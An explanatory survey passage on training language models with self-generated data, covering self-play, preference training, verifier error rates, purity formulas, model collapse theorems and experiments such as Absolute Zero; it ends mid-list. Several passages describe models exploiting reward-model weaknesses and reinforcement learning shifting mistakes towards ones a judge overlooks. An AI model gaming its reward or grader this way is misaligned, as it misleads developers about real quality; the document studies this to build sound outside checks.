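# External quality checks for self-generated AI training data

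## Self-generated training data and what counts as an outside check

Self-generated training data is material that an AI system produces and that an automatic rule or the system's developers keep to improve that system or its successor. It includes practice problems, answers to them, judgments about which answer is better, and small programs the system can reuse. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the growing interest in such data: expert-written data is expensive and scarce, and human feedback may teach a model little once the model is about as capable as its supervisors.

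Every method that trains a model on self-generated data depends on a score to choose what to keep or reinforce. That score can rise when real quality does not, and repeated training on model-generated data can reduce a model's quality or variety, which researchers call model collapse. An outside check is a test whose tasks and grader played no part in the training loop's choices, so it can reveal when the score and real quality differ.

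### Language models and rewards

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, after only this stage of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

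Developers therefore train the model further. Lambert sorts the methods into instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, which he regards as largely a matter of style; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, something assigns that output a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The algorithm has no other information about the output's quality, so a mistaken reward changes the weights just as effectively as a correct one.

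### Self-play

In self-play, a model or copies of it both set the challenge and attempt it. The best-known early example is AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It started from random play and was given only the rules. For any position, its network produced a probability for each move and a forecast v of the result, and a search used these to choose moves for both players. When a game ended, the rules determined the outcome z as −1, 0 or +1 for a loss, draw or win. Training then reduced the squared error (z − v)² and shifted the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search had favoured. The updated network played the next games.

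A chess program never has to invent its own problems. A language model in self-play does, so the loop needs two roles, a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, set out the cycle for programming tasks:

1. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program on the input. The output becomes the answer key.
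3. A gate decides whether the problem enters the training pool. The strict version admits only programs that run without error and give the same output twice.
4. The solver, usually the same model under a different prompt, predicts the output without running the program.
5. Both roles receive rewards, and the algorithm updates the weights.

The gate determines which problems the model trains on, and the reward determines how training on those problems changes the model's weights. Developers can make either one strict and leave the other loose. Pu and colleagues found in experiments that these two choices have very unequal effects.

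### Preference training

Many requests to a language model have no answer key. Preference training uses comparisons instead, and its origin, also history by now, lies in work on Atari games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out how hard it is to write a reward for scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensors. A rough attempt will often produce behaviour that scores well and still fails to satisfy anyone. So they showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict the choices. It gives each clip a total score r and converts scores into a probability:

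P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If clip A scores one point higher than clip B, the predicted chance that the person picks it is 73%. A two-point lead raises that to 88%. The agent then trained to maximize the predicted score. People kept supplying new comparisons during training, which stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

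In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score highly with the reward model, using about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. OpenAI named the resulting model InstructGPT. After the first stage, the answers are the model's own. People judge them in the second stage, and the reward model judges them in the third. Developers can also have another language model make the second-stage comparisons, in which case the judgments in both stages come from models.

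### Skill libraries

A skill library is a growing store of programs or written procedures that an agent has made and can retrieve for later tasks. An agent here is a language model running in a loop with tools. The usual historical reference is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which describes an agent of the same name for the video game Minecraft. OpenAI's GPT-4 suggested a task suited to the agent's current state and wrote a program to carry it out. The game ran the program and returned error messages or notes, such as a shortage of wooden planks, and GPT-4 revised the code. A second instance of GPT-4 acted as critic, judging from the agent's state and the task whether the program had succeeded. If the critic judged that it had, the system added the program to the library. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moved on to another task. For each new task, the system retrieved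 the five stored programs whose descriptions matched best and added them to the prompt.

None of this altered GPT-4's weights, which the researchers could not access. Many later systems also leave the model's weights unchanged. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, compares 35 representative systems, and only four store skills in weights, mostly as adapters, which are small add-on sets of numbers. The rest keep code, instructions or records outside the model. Any improvement in these agents depends on both the model and its library, and can vanish if someone removes the library. Li's comparison also uses "verified" for many kinds of checks, from unit tests and trial runs to a judging model with a scoring guide.

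### When a check becomes part of the loop

A Python interpreter and a proof checker are both external to the language model, and persuasive prose cannot change their verdicts. But once a training loop uses those verdicts to select problems or reward answers, the interpreter or checker is part of the loop, and a rising pass rate shows only that training is achieving what it optimizes. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) counted how often published studies separate guiding the loop from checking its results. They use the term "development signal" for any feedback that guides a loop's choices, which can include a unit test, a game result, a reference answer or a judging model's opinion.

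Board games illustrate the difference. In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, each new version played the best earlier one and replaced it only if it won 55% of the games. The results determined which version generated the next round of training games, so they were a development signal. Silver and colleagues held AlphaZero's 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, after training had finished, so the results could not influence training. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72.

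An outside check needs independent tasks and an independent grader. Chen, Zhu and Zheng require that nobody has used the tasks to select changes, choose which saved version to report, or tune settings. Scores contain random noise, so selecting changes on the same tasks can raise the score without any real improvement. For example, a loop might try 99 useless changes and keep each one that beats the current best score on a fixed set of development tasks. If the noise is independent across candidates and normally distributed, the loop will on average accept about four of these changes and end with a score roughly 2.5 standard deviations of the noise above where it began. The expected gain on fresh tasks is zero. Real loops reuse tasks and so have correlated errors, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng offer these figures as a reference point, not a bound.

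Researchers can meet the condition by creating the test after development ends. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes repairing a package of skills for robots and other embodied agents on development layouts, then testing it on layouts drawn after the package is frozen. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) likewise measures improvement by an independently assessed outcome on held-out tasks, which no one has used for training or selection.

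New tasks are of little help, however, if the grader repeats the mistakes that training rewarded. Suppose the judging model in a loop favours long answers and the system learns to write them. The same judge will favour long answers to new questions too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng put a size on the resulting error. Let b(s) be the development judge's bias towards system s. Let λ be the degree to which the final grader shares that bias, with λ = 0 for a grader whose errors are unrelated and λ = 1 for the same judge used in the same way. Provided the final grader's other errors average out, the measured gain exceeds the true gain by an expected

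λ × [b(final system) − b(initial system)].

Using a judge from another company does not guarantee λ = 0, since different families of models can share a bias. Estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to b, such as an executable test, a panel of experts with known agreement, or a fixed set of labelled answers. The rules of chess determined the results of both AlphaZero's training games and its match against Stockfish. Under the formula, this overlap is harmless because the rules determine the winner without error, so the final grader had no bias to inherit.

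Early preference research made some use of both kinds of independence. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so the test prompts came from customers absent from the training data. They also asked contractors who had produced no training data to compare answers, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. This is good evidence that the model had not merely fitted the tastes of a few individuals. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because both groups were expressing preferences and could have liked the same errors. Christiano and colleagues had a firmer check because their standard games and robot tasks had a true score, which they hid from the agent and used to evaluate what the agent had learned.

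### One problem from proposal to final test

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on programming problems that the models wrote themselves. An invented problem of the same type shows where each check happens. Suppose a model proposes a function that takes a list of whole numbers, removes any repeats, and adds up every second remaining number, starting with the first. It also supplies the input 4, 7, 4, 1, 9. Removing the second 4 leaves 4, 7, 1, 9, so the correct output is 4 + 1 = 5.

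Python now runs the function. To pass the gate, the function must finish without error, avoid a list of risky software packages, and give the same result on a second run. This problem passes and enters the pool with 5 as its answer key. The gate checks that the problem has a definite answer but not whether it is worth studying, and valid problems enter the pool even if they earn the proposer no reward.

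Next the solver makes, say, eight attempts. Two give the correct answer, 5. In the other six, the solver overlooks the repeat, adds 4, 4 and 9, and answers 17. Python compares each answer with the key. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, and a wrong one in the proper format gets −0.5. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, here 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, but it is 0 if the success rate is exactly 0 or 1. The algorithm then updates the weights.

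Pu and colleagues also study a self-consistency reward, which doesn't use the answer key. Each answer earns the share of attempts that agree with it. Here each 17 would earn 0.75 and each 5 only 0.25, so the update would push the model towards the wrong answer, 17.

Everything up to this point, including the interpreter's correct verdicts, is a development signal. For an outside check, Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on problems that people had written: three programming benchmarks and six sets of mathematics problems, including AIME, an American school competition. One model, with 7 billion weights, rose from an average of 56.6 to 61.6 in programming and from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics. A related model with less earlier training on code improved on most of the tests but fell from 73.2 to 71.3 on the programming benchmark HumanEval+. The rewards inside the loop could not reveal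 that loss because they covered only self-written problems. Python also graded the programming benchmarks, but this does not weaken the check, because the problems and their test cases were new and the interpreter accurately reports what a program does.

### How often a check errs

A verifier, in the broad sense, is anything that accepts or rejects an output, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a judging model. Its true positive rate is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts.

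*Absolute Zero* runs each program twice to screen out those whose output varies. A program that returns one of two values at random, with equal chances, will produce matching outputs half the time, so the test's false positive rate for such programs is 50%. For a program that returns its alternative value on one run in ten, the rate is 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). Ten runs would cut these rates to about 0.2% and 35%, but Zhao and colleagues used two to save computing time. By contrast, the ban on risky packages rejects harmless programs that load one of them, which lowers the true positive rate and narrows the range of problems.

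The share of errors in the training data depends on these two rates and on how often the solver is right. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 500 out of 1,000 answers are correct, it accepts 450 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. If only 100 are correct, it accepts 90 of each. The judge therefore lets in the largest proportion of errors on hard problems, where the model has the most left to learn.

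Repeating a check helps only if the runs are independent and each is accurate enough. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, considers a checker that accepts each correct item with probability at least two-thirds and each wrong item with probability at most one-third. A majority vote over N independent runs then errs with probability at most e^(−N/18), which is below 0.4% for 101 runs. A judging model that makes the same mistake every time meets neither condition. Lu concludes that repeated agreement from a learned judge is no reason to trust it.

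### A ranking of feedback sources

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and arranged the available signals by reliability, from most to least:

| Feedback source | Examples | How a bad item can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | Proof checkers, type systems | The formal statement differs from what its author meant |
| Program execution | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | The tests miss the case that fails |
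| Learned judges | Reward models, language models as judges | The judge has a flaw that training exploits |
| The model's own signals | Confidence, agreement among its answers | The model is confident and wrong |

Signals lower in the table are less reliable but cover a wider range of tasks. A language model can grade a letter of condolence, for example, while a proof checker cannot. Chen, Wang and Qu add that the systems with the strongest record of self-improvement tend to use signals from the upper rows. They describe this as "a qualitative pattern we observe throughout the corpus, not a measured law". That caution is warranted because the pattern comes from comparing different systems on different tasks, and mathematics and programming may suit self-improvement for reasons besides their good verifiers. For the bottom row they do cite a direct measurement, *The Mirror Loop*, though it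 concerns the revision of answers rather than training. Models from three providers criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of change from round to round fell by 55%, and a single verification step in the third round increased it again.

Whether a check counts as an outside check depends on whether it influenced the training, not on its rank. A proof checker that supplies the reward is a development signal, even though it is highly reliable. A group of human readers can be an outside check despite offering no formal guarantee, provided their judgments did not influence the training. The ranking also covers only ways of finding out whether an output meets a given target, not whether the target was a good one.

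### Four meanings of quality

Correctness is the meaning that verifiers mostly address. An answer matches the truth, or a program does what its specification requires.

Training data can be correct without being useful for learning. A solver has nothing left to learn from a valid problem that it always gets right, so the *Absolute Zero* proposer earns no reward for such a problem. Zhao and colleagues base this reward on the solver's success rate, which they use to estimate how much the model would improve by training on the problem. Measuring that improvement directly would require training with and without the material and comparing the results on held-out tasks.

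Transfer is success on tasks unlike those in training. Zhao and colleagues found transfer to mathematics from a loop that contained only programming problems. The two 7-billion-weight models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, while models trained on programming problems from human sources gained an average of 0.65. A better score does not always mean that a model can solve a wider range of tasks. Lu built a program-repair agent that could solve 2,187 different tasks by trying candidates in order, which took an average of 1,094 calls to the verifier. When the agent used counterexamples from failed attempts, the average fell to about 10. Its score under a tight limit on calls would have risen sharply, even though the set of tasks it could solve had not changed.

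Whether people value a model's answers is another separate question. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with two versions of GPT-3 trained on large collections of public language benchmarks. Their contractors judged each model's answers to actual customers' requests against those of a common baseline. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to the baseline's 73% of the time, and those of the benchmark-trained models 27% and 30% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say the training fitted InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly those contractors and the researchers themselves, and not to human values in general.

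## Mathematical results on filtering self-generated data

### The purity of accepted data

A verifier improves training data by changing its mix of correct and wrong outputs. Let p be the share of a model's outputs that are correct, TPR the verifier's true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. Of all outputs, a share p·TPR is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)·FPR is wrong and passes. The purity of the accepted data, which statisticians call precision, is therefore

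purity = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

If a model is right 30% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct outputs and 10% of its wrong ones, the purity of the filtered data (the share that is correct) is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. If the verifier instead accepts half of the wrong outputs, purity falls to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.35), or about 0.44.

Rearranging the formula shows that the odds of an accepted item being correct are p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR, so the two rates affect purity only through their ratio. A very strict verifier with a TPR of 0.18 and an FPR of 0.02 gives the same 0.79 as the first verifier above, but the model must write five times as many outputs to fill the same dataset. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) separates the effects of purity and quantity when a model trains on programs it has written. One experiment compares training on 708 correct programs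 mixed with 236 wrong ones, on the 708 alone, and on the 708 padded with duplicates to 944. The paper concludes that precision determines how much generating more candidates helps, and that only one of the two kinds of verifier error is harmful.

The same formula applies when a model uses a verifier to pick its answers without any training. If the model keeps generating answers until the verifier accepts one, the chance that the accepted answer is correct approaches the purity. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines "verifier gain" as this limit minus the model's unaided accuracy, which is 49 percentage points for the first verifier in the example and 14 for the one with an FPR of 0.5. With a limited number of attempts, according to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the chance of success is the purity multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. For four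 attempts with the first verifier, this is 0.79 × 0.81, or 64%.

A fixed false positive rate does more damage as new correct material runs out, an effect that *NOVA* (2026) calls the contamination trap. Suppose a model writes 10,000 candidates for a growing collection, of which 5,000 are wrong, 4,990 are correct but already in the collection, and 10 are correct and new. A verifier with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of only 0.01 lets in 50 wrong items and 9 new correct ones, so about 85% of the additions are wrong.

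### Model collapse, with and without the old data

The fear that training on model output must end badly is older than most work on verifiers. As a small example of the mechanism, suppose we fit a normal distribution to 100 real measurements, replace them with 100 values drawn from the fitted curve, and repeat. With 100 points, the standard (maximum-likelihood) estimate of the variance is on average 1% too low, and this shrinkage compounds. The expected variance falls to 37% of the original after 100 rounds and below 1% after 500. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues, whose 2024 paper made the phenomenon widely known, distinguished an early stage, in which rare cases disappear, from a late one, in which the outputs have little variety.

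Much of the dispute is about discarding the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), they proved that test error grows linearly with the number of rounds if each round's data replace the previous round's, but stays below a fixed bound if data accumulate. Accumulation is the more realistic assumption for text on the web, since old pages mostly remain when new ones appear.

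*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives an exact condition for estimates of a normal distribution to converge on the truth. Each round adds a batch of real and generated points to the pool, with no labels to distinguish them. If the pool started with 100 real points, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true variance, even if everything added later is generated. Converging on the true distribution, however, requires fresh real data. The condition depends on the real share of each new batch multiplied by the batch's share of the whole pool. The estimates converge if and only if the sum of these products over all rounds grows without limit. Any constant real share is enough, however small. With batches of equal size, a real share that declines like 1/log t in round t is also enough, but a decline like 1/√t is not.

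Convergence can be very slow. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the estimated mean improves at the best possible rate as long as less than half of each batch is generated. The rate worsens above one half and becomes arbitrarily slow as the generated share approaches 100%. A guarantee about infinitely many rounds is therefore of little use to a developer who will run only five.

*Context Collapse* cites a far more alarming result, a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Part of the apparent conflict with more reassuring results comes from differing definitions of "collapse". *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data. A model whose error stays bounded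 can meet that definition, but it doesn't meet the more common one, progressive decline until the model is useless. For someone deciding whether to add self-generated data to a fixed stock of real data, a more useful test than either definition is whether the resulting model is better than the one they already have.

### A threshold for selection

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, gave an early answer for data that has passed through a verifier. Their setting has two overlapping clouds of points, each normally distributed, and a classifier that must learn which cloud a point belongs to. An existing model supplies the labels and gets a share e of them wrong. A verifier then keeps or discards each labelled point independently of the others. In the limit of unlimited data, a new classifier trained on what remains reaches the best possible accuracy if e is below

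p* = 1 / (1 + FPR/TPR),

and an accuracy of zero if e is above it. Since e is 1 − p in the notation used earlier, the condition amounts to a purity above one half. The two verifiers in the opening example fall on opposite sides. The model there is wrong 70% of the time, and p* is 0.90 for the verifier with an FPR of 0.1 but 0.64 for the one with an FPR of 0.5.

The jump from perfect to perfectly wrong depends on having only two labels. Every wrong label is then the opposite of the right one, so a classifier trained on mostly wrong labels learns to predict the opposite of the correct label. Feng and colleagues propose measuring p* before training to predict how useful a verifier will be, and they tried it on two tasks without this two-label structure.

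In the first experiment, a small network estimated the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which an ordinary program can compute exactly. Its usual answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When the researchers used the true values to choose the best of 50 candidate answers, the figure rose to 60.4%. When they used the network's own probabilities to choose, it was 19.2%, even though the candidates often included a much better answer.

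Feng and colleagues then trained new networks on up to 10 million generated answers, using verifiers that accepted every correct answer and a set fraction of the wrong ones. Without filtering, the new network was worse than the old network that generated the data, despite training on 50 times as many examples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new network overtook the old one at a p* of about 0.65, which Feng and colleagues describe as close to the old network's error rate. That error rate was about 80% at the 1% tolerance, so the match is loose. By the purity formula, only about a third of the accepted answers were correct at the crossing point. This was probably enough because many of the "wrong" answers were near misses, since two-thirds of the old network's answers were within 2% of the truth. The proxy p* ranked the verifiers well, but the exact threshold from the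 theory did not hold in this experiment.

The second task was news summarization with Meta's Llama-2, scored by word overlap with professionally written summaries. Feng and colleagues trained the model on an eighth of the available articles and had it summarize all of them. A model trained on the eighth of these generated summaries that best matched the human ones outperformed a model trained on all the human summaries. Selection by a fine-tuned Llama-3, a better summarizer, did about as well as random selection, whereas Llama-2's selection of its own summaries improved results. The measured p* ranked the selection methods in the same order. A verifier's value depends on how well it judges the generator's particular errors, which its general ability predicts poorly. The self-selection result also requires caution because the model was summarizing articles outside its original training set,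 and Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to the information in those articles.

### Repeated rounds and the verifier's own errors

Self-improvement loops filter data repeatedly. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated filtering in linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Their verifier has its own set of coefficients, called its knowledge centre, and accepts a data point if it lies close enough to what those coefficients predict. The verifier's bias is the distance from its knowledge centre to the true coefficients.

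One number is enough to see what happens. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10. A model trained on little data estimates 8 and generates answers scattered around 8. The verifier accepts answers near its centre c, so the accepted ones average somewhere between 8 and c, and retraining moves the model to that average. If each round halves the distance to c and random noise is negligible, the estimates are:

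| Round | Centre 10 (no bias) | Centre 10.5 | Centre 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 9.25 | 10.50 |
| 2 | 9.50 | 9.88 | 11.75 |
| 3 | 9.75 | 10.19 | 12.38 |
| 5 | 9.94 | 10.42 | 12.84 |
| Limit | 10.00 | 10.50 | 13.00 |

With a verifier centred on 10.5, the error falls from 2 to about 0.12 in two rounds, then rises back to 0.5. With a verifier centred on 13, the model ends up worse than it began, even though its estimate after one round is the most accurate of the three. A one-round experiment can therefore misrank verifiers that will be used for many rounds.

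The early gain comes from a reduction in variance. Suppose the starting estimate is right on average but has variance V, the verifier's bias is b, and each round multiplies the distance to the centre by ρ, a number between 0 and 1. The expected squared error after k rounds is then

ρ^(2k)·V + (1 − ρ^k)²·b².

The first term is the noise left over from the small original dataset, which shrinks every round. The second is the bias the model takes on from the verifier, which grows towards b². Yi and colleagues prove the full version, which adds a sampling noise term that vanishes if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. With a stricter verifier, the estimate converges to the same centre faster. Without a verifier, nothing pulls the estimate in any direction, so accumulating data can limit the damage but cannot produce sustained improvement.

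Their experiments matched the predictions. An image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained for 40 rounds on the best tenth of its own output scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better. Training on all 60,000 real images gave 17.6. Retraining without a filter severely degraded the images, and with weak verifiers, quality plateaued early or declined. The strongest verifier was trained on the 60,000 real images, so its accept-or-reject decisions indirectly gave the generator information from them.

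*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows that even a perfectly accurate verifier needs careful use. Like Yi and colleagues, Sheen and Zhou study linear regression, but their inputs vary at random instead of being fixed along separate directions. The model adds random noise of size σ to its answers, and the verifier accepts answers whose true error is below a threshold δ. With too little noise, the model repeats its existing predictions, and the verifier mostly selects cases that the model already gets right. Moderate noise produces some answers that are better than the model's own prediction, which retraining can learn from. When retraining updates all the coefficients and δ is small relative to σ, the error inherited from the original model shrinks in proportion to (δ/σ)⁴, so halving the threshold cuts it roughly sixteenfold. It then falls geometrically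 over repeated rounds.

A tighter threshold also leaves fewer accepted examples. Sheen and Zhou find that when retraining updates only some coefficients and freezes the rest, the error first falls and then rises as the threshold tightens. Many language-model developers similarly train small adapters on top of frozen weights. The quality of a filtered dataset depends on the number and variety of the remaining examples as well as their purity.

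### Two measures of the room for self-improvement

In all these results, the verifier adds information that the model lacks. A model that judges its own answers can benefit only if it is better at judging than at answering. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation–verification gap as the average quality of a model's answers after weighting them by a verifier's scores, minus their average quality before. For a single question and a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the gap is purity minus p. If the retrained model reproduces the weighted answers to within an error ε, its gain in that round is within ε of the gap. A model with no gap has nothing to gain from the procedure, even if it generates more answers.

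Song and colleagues measured the gap by drawing 128 answers per question from models in several families. On school mathematics, the smallest models had almost no positive gap. As a share of the remaining room for improvement, the gap grew steadily with pre-training compute, at least for some ways of asking the model to judge. On factual trivia, the gap was below one percentage point at every size, including for a model with 72 billion weights that answered 41% of questions correctly. A model that never learned a fact is no better at recognizing it than at stating it. Although Sudoku solutions are easy to check, only the largest models had a substantial gap on Sudoku, and for one of them filtering raised accuracy from about 9% to 26%.

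The gap fell close to zero after two or three rounds, at a similar pace for all model sizes from 7 to 72 billion weights. The models became more likely to produce a correct answer in a few attempts but less likely to produce at least one in many attempts, which suggests that rare correct solutions were disappearing. Two models improved by more than their gap allowed in the first round, but Song and colleagues traced this false gain to the models learning to put answers in the format the test required.

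Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn the idea into a forecast. They measure solver capability by U_s, the model's average uncertainty about an answer it draws at random, and verifier capability by U_v, its uncertainty about the best of several answers by its own judgment. Lower is better for both, and the solver–verifier gap is G = U_s − U_v. They assume that the gap drives both quantities down, at rates proportional to α for the solver and a smaller β for the verifier. The gap then decays exponentially to some residual level G∞, and the solver's final uncertainty is

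U_s(final) = U_s(start) − [α/(α − β)] × [G(start) − G∞].

If the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.7 (lower is better), and α is three times β, both end at 0.55 when the gap closes completely. The solver finishes better than the verifier began because the verifier also improves, but the starting gap and the two rates still determine the end point.

Curves of this form fitted ten rounds of training closely. They describe the observed pattern, as Sun and colleagues say, and don't follow from how neural networks work. Uncertainty is also a weak stand-in for quality, since a model can grow more certain of a wrong answer. Accuracy did rise in these experiments, from 30% to 45% for Phi-4-mini on competition mathematics, but it was measured on the training questions. Adding answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, raised accuracy by another 1.2 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and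 3.4 for a second model. On easier problems, where the stronger model's advantage was small, adding its answers changed accuracy by +0.1 and −0.8 points. The timing of the outside answers made little difference.

### Learnable information gain

A self-play loop with no outside input seems to face a harder barrier. Its problems, answers and judgments all come from the same weights, and processing a fixed source cannot create new information in Claude Shannon's sense, which measures uncertainty in bits. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that this limit applies to learners with unlimited computing power, and that a real model can gain from making explicit what its weights contain only implicitly. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so a proposer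 can use little computation to write problems from which a solver has a great deal to learn.

To measure this, Liu and colleagues look for the model P, within a limited computing budget, that minimizes

(length of P's description) + (average of log 1/P(data)).

The first part of the measure counts reusable structure, which Liu and colleagues treat as the learnable information in the data, and the second counts what still looks random. Trivial problems score low on both. Problems far beyond the learner have little learnable structure and a lot of apparent noise. In small runs modelled on *Absolute Zero*, the learnable information in successive rounds of problems fluctuated sharply and did not steadily increase. Liu and colleagues caution that few others have tested the measure, and that learnable structure may not be useful for the task at hand.

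Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same term in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* for something simpler to compute. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's problems and answers, then measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict. If the small model fits perfectly, the difference equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and entropy measures variety.

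They tracked this signal for 15 rounds in six existing self-improvement methods, all on one model with 4 billion weights. In every case accuracy rose, levelled off and then declined, and the signal dropped below a preset threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. In the run they examined most closely, accuracy reached 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15, and the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts fell from 75% to 56%. Stopping when the signal stayed low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3% across the six methods, compared with 39.0% without this rule.

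The signal is useful for deciding when to stop because it needs no labelled answers, but without them it cannot show that a round was good. The small model measures only how predictable the text is, so a batch of novel mistakes raises the score as readily as one of novel correct solutions.

### Repeated training of OLMo-2 on its own text

Most of these theorems concern models with only a few parameters. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested repeated self-training on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an openly documented family of language models. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens (words or word fragments) and was then trained on them. It started each text with no prompt, or with 3 or 64 tokens from the original training corpus. In some runs, the smaller model wrote three times as much, and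 the researchers kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text.

Average scores on six benchmarks fell in every unfiltered condition. When texts were generated without a prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 59.9 to 59.5, 58.9 and 58.6 over three rounds, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 65.3 to 64.5, 64.2 and 63.6. The models also got worse at predicting the original corpus over the three rounds, although the larger one improved in the first. The perplexity filters gave averages of 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 after one round, so none beat the starting model. The decline was slow and much less severe than in the toy examples.

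Nakamura and colleagues repeated the training with real text to check whether the procedure was at fault. The smaller model improved, to 60.6 with one corpus and 66.3 with another. The larger model scored 65.3 and 65.1, no better than before but above the 64.5 it reached after training on its own text. The result of the control is therefore clearer for the smaller model.

The filter in this study used only the model's own predictions. Low perplexity indicates that text is typical, but such text may be false or poorly reasoned, so there was no reason to expect a large generation–verification gap. The result agrees with the theory for loops without an informative verifier, but does not show what would have happened with a good one. Nakamura and colleagues also suggest that successes reported elsewhere come from human-designed procedures that add outside intelligence. That is plausible, but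 they did not run such a procedure for comparison.

### Assumptions that fail for language models

Linear regression has one correct set of coefficients, and we can measure how far any estimate is from it. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model. A summary can become more accurate and less readable in the same round, and we can't use a theorem about distance to the truth to judge whether that is progress.

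The purity formula also pools questions of very different difficulty. Suppose half of a model's questions are easy, with 90% of its answers correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A perfect verifier removes every wrong answer, but 90% of the remaining answers are to easy questions. Unless the developer rebalances the data, each round gives the model less practice on the hard questions, where it needs practice most. In self-play, the proposer also changes the questions, so p has no fixed value.

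The most serious departure is that the verifier's error rates can change, whereas the threshold in *Beyond Model Collapse* treats them as constants. A model judge's false positive rate (FPR) can be measured, but a rate measured on today's outputs may not hold after reinforcement learning, which also rewards the mistakes that the judge accepts. In the opening example, suppose the model is still right 30% of the time after training, but its mistakes shift towards ones the verifier overlooks, raising the FPR from 0.1 to 0.5. The share of outputs that pass then rises from 34% to 62%, while the purity of the accepted data falls from 0.79 to 0.44.

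## Self-play experiments with program execution and proof checkers

Some self-play loops that use a Python interpreter or a proof checker collapse, even though these tools should avoid the rising error rates that affect model judges. Others produce thousands of correct solutions to problems of little use.

### The gate and the reward, varied separately

Pu and colleagues ran the programming loop described earlier on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights. They varied three parts of it:

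- The solver's reward depended either on matching Python's actual output or on agreement among its 16 attempts.
- The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's success rate. The researchers measured success against either Python's output or the output that the proposer had claimed for its own program.
- The gate was either strict (two matching runs) or off, admitting any proposal the software could parse.

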